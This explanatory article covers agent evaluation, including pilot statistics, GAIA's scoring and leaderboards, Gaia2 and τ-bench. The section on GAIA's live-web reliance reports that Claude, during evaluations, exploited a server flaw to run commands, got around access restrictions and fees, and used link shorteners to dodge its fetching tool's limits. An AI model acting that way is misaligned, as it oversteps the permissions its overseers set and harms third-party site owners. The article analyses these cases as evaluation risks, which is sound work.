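# Evaluating AI agents on multi-step tool use: GAIA, τ-bench and the limits of small pilot evaluations

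## What an agent evaluation tries to estimate

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act in steps and use tools, such as a web search or a company's booking database. In an agent evaluation, the evaluator gives the agent a set of tasks, checks what it did, and usually reports the percentage on which it succeeded. Two widely used evaluations are GAIA, which consists of research questions with one short answer each, and τ-bench, in which the agent talks with a customer and has a database to use and a rulebook to follow. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a product, and companies use them to decide whether an agent is ready for real customers.

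The percentage of tasks an agent passes can estimate several different quantities, and a small test measures some of them far better than others. The quantities differ because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and because the tasks in the test are a small part of the work it will meet later.

### One rebooking, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an airline to move her flight from Thursday to Friday. The language model handling her request can only produce text, so it cannot open her reservation itself. The developer therefore gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. To see the booking, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function. Here the function is a reservation lookup, and the input is her booking number. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the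 developer's application then runs the function and sends the result back to the model, which either writes a reply or makes another tool call. This repeats for as many calls as the task needs.

The lookup returns a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules don't allow to be changed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar example, in which the agent has to refuse the change and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. Our agent does the same, and the customer agrees. The agent searches Friday's flights, cancels the old reservation, books a new one and tells her so. The trajectory of this attempt is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results.

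A trajectory can look good even when the result is bad. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database, and a grader who reads only the closing message can fail to notice that there isn't one.

The scaffold is everything around the model in this example: the prompts, the tool definitions, the step loop, the memory and the rules for retrying. If the flight search times out, whether the same model completes the booking depends on whether the scaffold retries. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) treats the whole configuration as the thing under test, including the stopping rule and the resource budget, and argues that a claim about the model alone needs extra evidence, such as results from several scaffolds.

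*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed agent results from 22 benchmarks using a reliability coefficient that runs from 0, where a ranking is all noise, to 1, where it has no noise. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, which are meant to hold across scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. A company that tests a model in one scaffold therefore can't assume the results will hold when it deploys the model in another.

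### Tasks, runs and a pilot with 14 successes

A task is one test item, with its starting state and its criterion of success. In the rebooking task, the starting state includes the Thursday reservation, and the criterion might be that the database ends up with the Friday flight and without the old one. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. (Many papers say "trial".)

Since outcomes vary between runs, each task has a per-task success probability, which is the chance that a given agent succeeds on it in one run. This probability can't be observed directly, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, estimate it by running each task several times and taking the fraction of successes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 90% chance on one task and a 50% chance on another. The success rate is the average of these probabilities over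 tasks, which is 70% for this agent. An agent with a 70% chance on both tasks has the same success rate, though anyone working with both agents would notice the difference.

A pilot is a small evaluation, usually of ten to a hundred tasks with one or a few runs each, that comes before a larger test or a deployment. Anthropic recommends that developers begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because changes to an agent early in development tend to have effects large enough to see in a small sample. A more mature agent may need a larger and harder set. This is sound advice for noticing that a new prompt has helped a lot, but it does not imply that 20 tasks are enough to measure how reliable an agent is.

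In a hypothetical pilot evaluation, an airline tests an agent it is considering for its support desk. Its staff write 20 customer-service tasks, run the agent once on each, and count 14 successes. They report a 70% success rate to management.

### Three quantities behind one percentage

In the narrowest sense, 70% is the observed score, meaning that the agent succeeded on 14 of those 20 tasks that afternoon. If the grading was right, there is no uncertainty about this score, because it only describes what happened.

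Management probably takes the score to mean that the agent succeeds on about 70% of these tasks whenever someone runs them. That is the agent's long-run success rate on the list, the average it would reach if the airline ran the same 20 tasks thousands of times with nothing changed. The observed score is an estimate of that rate, but one run per task cannot show how good the estimate is. An agent that always succeeds on 14 of the tasks and always fails on the other six will score 14 on every run. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of ten cancellation tasks and a 50% chance on each of ten rebooking tasks also averages 14, nine from the cancellations and five from the rebookings, but its score on a single run will typically be about two successes higher or lower. The slide could then have said 60% or 80%. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025)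 object to the common practice of reporting one accuracy figure from one run because readers cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or luck.

The airline also wants to know how well the agent will handle next year's passengers, who will make requests that the pilot did not include. That is the agent's success rate on a target population, the whole range of tasks about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion.

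Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a compact way to connect the three. He treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions, and writes the score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the system would get on that question over many runs. For a task that ends in success or failure, it is simply the per-task success probability. The term ε_i is the luck of the particular run, which averages out to zero. The mean of the s_i over the 20 tasks is the observed score, and the mean of the x_i over the same tasks is the success rate on the list. The mean of x over the entire super-population, which Miller calls μ, is the success rate on the target population, provided the tasks really were drawn from it. It follows that

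observed score − μ = (observed score − list rate) + (list rate − μ)

where "list rate" is short for the long-run success rate on the list. The gap between the observed score and the list rate comes from the luck of the runs, and the airline can shrink it by running the same tasks again. The gap between the list rate and μ comes from which tasks happened to be on the list. A thousand reruns would leave it exactly where it was. Only more tasks, or better chosen ones, can reduce it.

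The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in official guidance. Its *New Report*, which summarizes a NIST publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST observes that evaluators often report a single figure that could be an estimate of either.

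### How far off an estimate is likely to be

Two statistical terms recur in everything written on this subject. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, due to chance. Suppose a hundred airline teams each drew their own 20 tasks at random from the same population and ran the same agent once on each. Their hundred scores would scatter around the true rate, and the standard error measures the width of that scatter. For results that are either success or failure, Miller gives the formula

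standard error = √( s̄ (1 − s̄) / n )

where s̄ is the observed score and n the number of tasks. In his worked example, a fictional model that scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics problems has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. For 14 successes in 20 tasks the same formula gives about 10 points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

A 95% confidence interval turns this into a range. If the whole study were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true value. Miller calculates the interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives roughly 50% to 90% for the airline. With so few tasks, this range is only approximate.

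Reports often give a confidence interval without saying what it estimates. In NIST's comparison of methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of questions) were wider than those for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed set), because they also have to allow for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. NIST also found that the simple standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. For example, if an agent always passes the same 14 of 20 tasks, its success rate on those tasks is exactly 70%, and the standard error of 10 percentage points reflects only uncertainty about tasks that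 were not on the list.

The formula also depends on assumptions about the test data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists conditions that together justify inferring expected performance on new cases from a test score, and adds that weaker versions can sometimes be enough. The test data must be independent of the system, so that, for instance, nobody trained the model on them. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. The second condition is doubtful for the airline's pilot, because staff wrote the tasks by hand, and people asked to invent test cases tend to remember the awkward ones. At best, then, the range from 50% to 90% applies to further tasks that the same staff would have written. The standard error does not account for any difference between those tasks and what passengers will ask. Hardy and colleagues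 similarly caution that, even if their results generalize to new tasks built like those in a benchmark, this does not establish that the benchmark represents all real-world uses.

### What a buyer or a safety reviewer needs to know

Almost nobody needs the observed score for its own sake. The long-run success rate on a fixed list of tasks is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a recent change made the agent worse at those particular tasks. Anthropic describes "regression" tests for this purpose, made of tasks the agent already handles and should complete nearly every time.

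A buyer usually wants to know the success rate on a target population made up of its own customers' requests, in the proportions in which they arrive. Those proportions can change the rate considerably. The agent in the earlier example, with a 90% chance on cancellations and a 50% chance on rebookings, has a success rate of 70% on a list split evenly between the two. If four in five real requests are rebookings and the rest are cancellations, its success rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%. Huang calls this kind of reweighting direct standardization, and it works only for types of request that the test included. If the pilot contained no claims for lost baggage, reweighting can't show how the agent handles them.

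Safety reviewers generally want to know about the target population too, but an average over it is a poor summary for their purpose. The six failures in the pilot could be six customers whom the agent wrongly sent to a human colleague, or six refunds to the wrong account, and the success rate on the slide would be 70% either way. Rabanser and colleagues criticize average success rates in general for counting a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. They also argue that the required reliability depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who does, and still be unacceptable when it acts alone. Reviewers need to know the chance of particular bad outcomes across the population, including on unusual requests that a list of 20 will probably miss.

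*Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten governmental members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

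The airline did none of this, as is common with pilot evaluations, and now has to make a decision with a result of 14 successes out of 20. It doesn't know whether the agent would succeed 14 times again on the same tasks, or do about as well on 20 tasks written by other people. The grader may also have marked some tasks wrongly, for example by recording a failure because of a mistake in the answer key. And real passengers, who ramble, change their minds and leave out their booking numbers, may not behave like the customers in the test.

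## How GAIA tests an assistant

Researchers at Meta, the AI platform Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project published GAIA in November 2023 to test general assistants, which are AI systems that browse, read files and calculate on a user's behalf. Every question has one short answer, which a few dozen lines of code can check. This limits the risk of a mistake in the answer key, which could have spoiled the airline's pilot evaluation.

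Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) built *GAIA* from tasks that are easy to understand but laborious to carry out, where one mistake along the way spoils the answer. They compare this to "proof of work", a technique in which a computer has to solve a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Many other test makers at the time were looking for questions that people find ever harder, such as those in professional exams.

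An easy GAIA question asks how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant has to identify the one who appears smaller and find out which astronaut group he belonged to. It then has to work out which member of that group spent the least time in space, leaving out those who never flew, and give that person's surname and time in space in minutes.

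### Writing and checking the questions

GAIA has 466 questions, some of which come with a file such as a spreadsheet, an image or a sound recording. The researchers wrote the first questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators from the data company Surge AI, who wrote more. Each question had to rest on a reliable source, such as a Wikipedia page. Its answer had to be a number or a few words that did not appear in plain text on the internet and would not change over time. The researchers advised annotators to combine several sources for the harder questions.

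The writer of a question also answered it and recorded the steps, the tools and the minutes this took. GAIA's three levels of difficulty come from those records:

- Level 1 questions need no tools, or one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and tools.

These limits are loose. The writer of the acne question listed eight steps, from opening a search engine to reading off the enrolment figure, yet the question is at Level 1. An AI system may also take a different route from the annotator's, or be able to supply part of the answer without looking it up. Still, every system that Mialon and colleagues tested in 2023 scored lower at Level 2 than at Level 1, and none solved any Level 3 questions, so the levels partly reflect how difficult the questions are for AI systems.

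Two more annotators then independently answered each of the 623 new questions. Of these, 68% were good as written, meaning that both annotators agreed with the writer, or that one did and the other had made a mistake. The team repaired or dropped the rest. A typical fault was failing to specify which version of a web page a question referred to, when the answer differed between versions. Writing, checking and repairing took about two hours of annotators' time per question.

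At Level 3, the hardest level, only 47% of the questions were good as written. The rest needed repair or removal, even though the writers had explicit instructions to avoid ambiguity. A company that writes its own pilot tasks and has nobody else attempt them should expect some to be faulty, especially the long ones.

GAIA's human score of 92% comes from the same check. It is the percentage of the two further annotators' answers to valid questions that were correct. It probably overstates human accuracy slightly, because a question that both annotators got wrong could not count as valid.

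The paper announced 166 questions with public answers and 300 with withheld ones, but the sets in use differ from that by one question. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which evaluates agents on the whole public "validation" set, lists 165 questions in it, with 53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3. That leaves 301 for the test set. Developers can grade their own agents on the validation set, though an agent may find the answers online. To get a test-set score, developers have to upload their agent's answers to the official leaderboard, which holds the answer key.

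### One question from prompt to grade

Before each question, the assistant receives the same formatting instructions. It should report its thoughts and finish with "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations, unless the question specifies otherwise.

One published question, which refers to a 2010 paper by Nedoshivina, is where Vietnamese specimens described by Kuznetzov were eventually deposited. The answer must be only the city's name, without abbreviations. Mialon and colleagues show two attempts by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Without web access, GPT-4 responded that it couldn't browse and gave "Unable to provide" as its final answer. With a browsing tool, it searched for the question's main words, found a catalogue entry for the specimens that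 mentions the Zoological Institute, St. Petersburg, and answered "Saint Petersburg".

The scoring code, which Hugging Face hosts alongside the leaderboard, uses a comparison method that depends on the form of the correct answer. "Saint Petersburg" is text with no comma or semicolon, so the code deletes all spaces and punctuation from both answers, puts them in lower case, and checks whether they are identical. Both become "saintpetersburg", so the run is a success. The catalogue entry spelled the name "St. Petersburg", which would have failed because it becomes "stpetersburg". An agent that found the right page and copied the name exactly would therefore have scored zero on this question.

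For numbers, the code removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas, then checks that the result exactly equals the correct answer. The correct answer to the acne question is 90, so "90.0" passes and "90 participants" fails because the code can't convert it to a number. The code splits lists at every comma and semicolon and requires the same items in the same order. No answer gets partial credit. Mialon and colleagues call this scoring method a "quasi exact match".

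The method is fast and gives the same grade every time, but it can't distinguish an agent that doesn't know the answer from one that phrases it badly. The astronaut question, as printed in the paper, includes an instruction to use commas as thousands separators, but the correct answer is given as "White; 5876". An assistant that followed the instruction and wrote "White; 5,876" would fail, because the code would split its answer into three items and the key has only two.

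Such problems can affect whole evaluations. *KAIJU* (2026) reports 15.7% on GAIA for its best configuration, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and notes that GAIA requires bare values while the system writes reasoned responses. Some of the system's failures may therefore come from formatting, though the paper attributes the failures mainly to the model and its general-purpose tools. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* avoids this problem by adding a check on meaning to the answer matching. This is reasonable, but it makes the scores hard to compare with official ones.

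Published scores also come from different sets of questions. *KAIJU* used the 127 validation questions that need only text. *ReThinker* (2026) used a text-only selection of 103, with 39 questions at Level 1, 52 at Level 2 and 12 at Level 3. Level 3 makes up about 12% of that selection, compared with about 16% of the full validation set, so an agent would probably score a little higher on the selection even if text-only questions were no easier than the others.

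### Scores in 2023 and 2026

In the original results, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The plugins let the model browse the web or run code, and the researchers chose them by hand for each question, guessing which ones it needed. They call the result an "oracle" estimate because it shows what GPT-4 might do with ideal tool selection, and others couldn't easily reproduce it. When the questions were typed into a search engine, the first page of results gave the answer to 7.4% of Level 1 questions and none of the others.

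The official GAIA leaderboard lists an entry by CustomGPT.ai Research Lab, dated 3 June 2026, that scored 93.36% on the test set, slightly above the human score. The company's own account, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), reports this as 281 correct answers out of 301.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation questions | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
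| Test questions | 93 | 159 | 49 | 301 |
| Human annotators, 2023 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% |
| CustomGPT.ai, test set, June 2026 | 97.85% | 91.82% | 89.80% | 93.36% |

The Level 3 figure in the last row comes from the company and corresponds to 44 correct answers out of 49. The leaderboard shows 87.76%, or 43 out of 49, but with that count the three levels don't add up to the 281 correct answers implied by its overall percentage.

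The winning entry is an ensemble in which one scaffold passes work to several models. The two sources list different models. The leaderboard lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a small Nvidia model for assigning work and a Qwen mathematics model, while the company mentions Claude for reasoning, Gemini for vision and OpenAI models where useful. The company trained no model of its own and attributes the result to its scaffold, which checks every step and tries another route whenever a source fails.

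Other high scores have similar origins. Steel.dev's *GAIA*, a page that tracks the official leaderboard, listed eight entries above 90% in April 2026 and described the top ones as multi-model ensembles. The two leaders each scored 92.36%, or 278 correct answers, three fewer than the June entry. One of them, from Alibaba Cloud, combined models from six developers. A score above 90% on this leaderboard is therefore evidence about an elaborate system rather than any one model in it.

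Agents that rely mainly on one model score lower in the available results. Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard covers the 165 validation questions and names a primary model for each agent. Its best result is 64.85%, for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. A newer Princeton page on reliability, *Benchmark*, lists 15 agents on GAIA, the most accurate at 79.2%. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a commercial agent, re-graded 803 stored validation runs with the official scorer and found an accuracy of about 75% on a single attempt. It does not claim to beat competitors, because the developers had not yet submitted answers for the test set. Older models, simpler scaffolds and a different set of questions could each explain part of the gap to 93%, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

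The scaffold alone can make a large difference to the score. On the Princeton leaderboard, two agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the same reasoning setting scored 64.24% and 35.76% on the same questions. Each score comes from a single run, and the agents may have differed in many ways. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, testing five models in three scaffolds on the Level 1 and 2 validation questions, with three attempts planned per question. He registered his predictions in advance and used the official scorer.

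One scaffold was a plain loop where the model alternated between reasoning and tool calls. Another made the model write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. At Level 2, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 points apart for GPT-5.5. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

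The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The plain loop also used a different web tool from the other scaffolds, so the gap doesn't come only from how each scaffold organized the work. Even 14 points is nearly as much as GPT-4 with plugins scored in total in 2023.

### What a GAIA score leaves out

GAIA grades only the final answer, so an agent can earn full marks with a lucky guess or a poor source. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 without tools solved some questions for which people had needed to browse, mostly because it had memorized facts that the intermediate steps required. Mialon and colleagues list the failure to grade an agent's route as a limitation, and explain that many routes can lead to the right answer and there is no simple way to grade them. They also argue that grading only the answer makes GAIA robust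 to randomness in a model's wording, but this doesn't mean that an agent will find the answer every time.

The questions also never require an agent to change anything. An agent may have to click through a website, but it never has to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting, because the researchers didn't want test runs to spam real sites. Rebooking the Thursday flight could therefore not be a GAIA task. An agent that reads airline policies perfectly might still cancel the wrong reservation, and GAIA can't detect that.

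Real requests are usually vaguer than GAIA's. One question shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported that standard in 2020, with a plus or minus sign and one decimal place. This detail leaves only one correct answer. A shopper would more likely ask whether the ice cream is unusually rich, and a good assistant would have to decide what that means, or ask. Mialon and colleagues accept that some of their questions sound unnatural for this reason. They say a useful assistant would answer a vague question by citing its sources or choosing the most trustworthy one, but that both are hard to grade objectively.

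Every question is in English, the annotators all lived in the United States, and many answers depend on English web pages. According to the paper, the benchmark can't establish whether an assistant is useful to people who don't speak English, who make up 80% of the world's population.

### Reliance on the live web

Unlike most benchmarks, which supply everything the system needs to answer, GAIA relies on websites run by other people for much of its material. This makes the test realistic, since a deployed research assistant uses the same web. However, the test may change between two runs of the same agent a year apart, because pages may have been edited, moved, or closed to automated visitors.

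The question writers tried to guard against web pages changing or disappearing by preferring sources that were likely to last and often specifying the date or version of a page. Later they also had to check each site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages the owner wants automated visitors to avoid. Mialon and colleagues found the questions robust to changes at the time, but expected the benchmark to decay and suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year.

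The tools also change. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 works out the colour of a parachute in the film *Goldfinger* by refining its first search. OpenAI then withdrew that version of the browsing tool, and the researchers could not reproduce the result with its replacement.

Today's agents spend a good part of their effort dealing with unreliable sources. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* reports that its agent revised its plan on about 38% of GAIA tasks, mostly to recover from a failed source. CustomGPT.ai built seven layers of fallbacks just for fetching a web page, and names live web data as one reason others may not reproduce its score exactly. A good GAIA result in 2026 thus depends partly on how well the agent can fetch web pages, which matters for a research assistant and much less for an agent that works only with a company's own database.

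Live access also carries risks for people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

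The report covers evaluations and internal use in general, not GAIA in particular. But an agent that has to find one exact number has an obvious reason to get past a blocked page, and GAIA's scoring would reward it for doing so. To avoid this, an evaluator can give the agent saved copies of the relevant pages, but must then decide in advance where the agent may look.

### Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a successor built by a team that includes some of GAIA's original developers, replaces the web with a simulated smartphone. The phone has twelve apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and cabs, and 101 tools for operating them. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios, of which 800 are original and 320 are variants with added difficulties such as random tool failures. The agent has to make changes, such as updating contacts or sending messages, and events happen while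 it works. In one scenario it asks colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Other requests are contradictory or impossible, and the agent should respond by asking the user for clarification. The agent can read anything, but the grader compares every action that changes something with a list that human annotators prepared. Its results matched human grading on 98% of 450 hand-graded runs.

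The simulated clock keeps running while the model is reasoning. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%. It solved 79.6% of the search scenarios, which are the closest to the original GAIA, and 51.9% of the ambiguous ones, but none of those with time limits. When the clock was stopped during its reasoning, it solved 34.4% of the timed scenarios, so slowness caused much of the problem. These results are old for the field, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, which also has GPT-5 in first place, has no entries after September 2025, so neither shows how well later models handle deadlines or unclear requests.

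## How τ-bench tests a customer-service agent

Unlike GAIA, τ-bench requires the agent to change records for a customer who explains what she wants a little at a time. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024. The name is short for "Tool-Agent-User", and the original version covers an online shop and an airline.

### One run, from greeting to stop signal

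Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database directly. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The airline database holds 500 users, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 US cities. The agent reaches these records only through tools. A read tool fetches a record, such as the details of an order, and a write tool changes one, for example by cancelling a reservation. The retail agent has seven write tools and eight others, and the airline agent has six write tools and seven others. The others include the read tools, a calculator and a tool that transfers the customer to a human. All the tools are ordinary code, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result.

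The agent's prompt contains a policy document. Under the retail policy, the agent must verify the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code. It must also describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The airline policy is longer and more arbitrary. For example, a gold member in business class gets three free checked bags, while a regular member in basic economy gets none. The agent may offer compensation for a delay only to certain customers, and only if they complain and ask for it.

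The tools enforce some of these rules. For example, the exchange tool returns an error if the order hasn't been delivered. The agent has to enforce the others itself. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't check whether a ticket qualifies, so an agent that misreads the policy can cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify.

A language model, called the user simulator, plays the customer by following hidden instructions. These give the customer's identity, goal and preferences, and sometimes a mood. The simulator can read the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. Yao and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the simulator. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies, to 1 for the simulator and 0 for the agent, so the same customer words her request differently from one run to the next.

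The agent may take at most 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages to the customer. The simulated customer sends a stop signal when it has no more requests, and the grading code then runs.

### Two checks on the result

The grade for a run, which the paper calls the reward, is the product of two numbers that can each be 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

τ-bench scores each run with two checks. The first, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the single end state that the researchers marked as correct. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every fact the task requires. The run fails if either check is 0.

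In one published task, a customer named Mei Davis has received an order and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. Her instructions add that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

She can do only one, because the shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. The return saves $54.04, the price of the bottle, and the exchange saves $41.64. To find this out, the agent has to look up her order and the prices of the available pet beds and chairs, in any sequence. The correct end state has one change, a return of the water bottle with the refund to a particular credit card. The required facts are the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

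Four hypothetical runs of this task would receive these grades:

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both amounts, gets a "yes", returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle without mentioning the exchange saving | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts, then makes the exchange | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts, then returns the bottle without asking | 1 | 1 | 1 |

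The message check is a plain text search, so "You'd save $54.04" passes and "about $54" fails. An agent that matched the two amounts to the wrong options would also pass this check, but in this task Mei would then probably choose the exchange, and the agent would fail the database check.

In the last row of the table, the agent violates the policy and still gets a perfect grade. Yao and colleagues use this case, a return made without the customer's confirmation, to show why a reward of 1 may be necessary for a successful run but isn't sufficient. The grade also misses any other misconduct that leaves the database as it should be. An agent could look up another customer's orders or invent a delivery promise and still get full marks. Some retail tasks require no change to the database, so an agent that correctly refuses a request and one that never understood it both pass the database check.

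If a task has more than one acceptable end state, an agent can behave well and still miss the reward of 1, because only one end state is marked as correct. Most of the work of building τ-bench went into ensuring that each task has only one acceptable end state.

### Writing tasks with only one correct outcome

The researchers first designed the database structure, tools and policies by hand, as simplified versions of real ones. GPT-4 then wrote most of the code that filled the databases with invented people, orders and flights. Humans wrote the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

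If a task's instructions don't specify how the customer wants to pay, the simulator may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the two runs will end with different databases. Only one can match the annotation, so an agent that served the customer perfectly both times would fail once. To find and fix such gaps, the authors wrote an instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the trajectory, tightened the wording and ran it again, until they were sure only one outcome was possible. They ran each retail task at least 40 times with this agent and inspected every task it rarely or never solved, since such a task may be faulty rather than just hard.

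This didn't catch every fault. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from Princeton University's HAL agent leaderboard project, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Yao and colleagues say that tuning the instructions with one agent may have introduced bias. An ambiguity that never caused GPT-4 Turbo to fail could easily have gone unnoticed and cause another model to fail.

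τ-bench describes its design as deliberately favoring quality over quantity, with a small number of carefully written tasks that are each run repeatedly. That is a reasonable choice for comparing models. But the requests are invented rather than drawn from customer records, so, as with the airline's hand-written pilot, it is uncertain how well the score reflects performance with real customers.

### The results of 2024

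Yao and colleagues tested twelve models, with at least three runs per task in the main results. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with success rates of 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored 44.2% and 34.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0% and 10.8%. Even GPT-4o had less than a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same retail task. These models are now far behind the best available, but the pattern of their mistakes is still useful to anyone reading failed runs.

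To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers examined one GPT-4o run of each retail task. It succeeded on 75 of the 115, or 65.2%, which is already four percentage points above the figure in the main results. Of the 40 failures, four came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. The agent was responsible for the other 36:

- In 20, it filled in a detail wrongly or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted a less bright lamp and preferred one with an AC adapter, and the agent failed to find the only lamp in the inventory that fitted.
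- In nine, it made a wrong decision because it missed or misunderstood a rule. A customer wanted to exchange two items from an order, and the agent exchanged one of them first, which used up the order's only exchange.
- In seven, it completed part of the request. Asked to correct the address on all of a customer's orders, it stopped after checking one.

Only the middle group of errors is mainly about the shop's policy. The largest group consists of errors in searching records and doing arithmetic, which would be errors even if the shop had no policy.

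Repeating such a test is cheap. A GPT-4o agent cost $0.38 per retail task and the simulated customer another $0.23, so one pass through all 115 tasks cost about $70. Input accounted for nearly all of the agent's cost, mainly because the model had to process the long policy and tool definitions again at every step.

### What happened without the policy document

Yao and colleagues reran the tasks without the policy document in the agent's prompt, because the failure counts can't show how often a successful agent was following the rules and how often it was just relying on common sense.

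| | Retail, with policy | Retail, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

(The main results give GPT-4o 35.2% on airline tasks, two points above the baseline here.)

Without the policy document, GPT-4o lost about two thirds of its successes on airline tasks. It must have been using the document, since it couldn't work out by common sense how many bags a silver member may check. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost almost nothing on these tasks, and the researchers infer that it couldn't handle the airline's complex rules even when it had them. On retail tasks, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points. The researchers suggest that most of its retail successes came from using the tools in an intuitive way. A high retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows rules, and the airline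 score is more informative for a company whose rules are unusual.

The experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the rules, though. Removing the policy left some retail rules in the prompt, because the exchange tool's description includes the limit of one return or exchange per order and the need for an explicit "yes". The retail score may also have hidden new violations, since neither check would have detected an agent that stopped asking for confirmation. The airline drop may exaggerate the effect of the rules, because the airline policy also contains facts, including the current date and time. Without those, an agent can't work out whether a customer booked within the past 24 hours, and so whether she can cancel.

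Even so, the method is worth copying. The airline with the 20-task pilot could rerun its agent without the rulebook. If the agent still passed about 14 tasks, management would have learned very little about compliance from the pilot.

### τ²-bench gives the customer tools

The customer in τ-bench can only talk, but someone whose phone has no signal also has to do things, such as turning off airplane mode, because the support agent can't operate the phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company where the simulated customer has 30 tools for reading and changing a simulated phone, and the agent has 13 tools for the company's records. To restore a traveller's mobile data, the agent may have to enable roaming on her line and then talk her through the settings on her phone.

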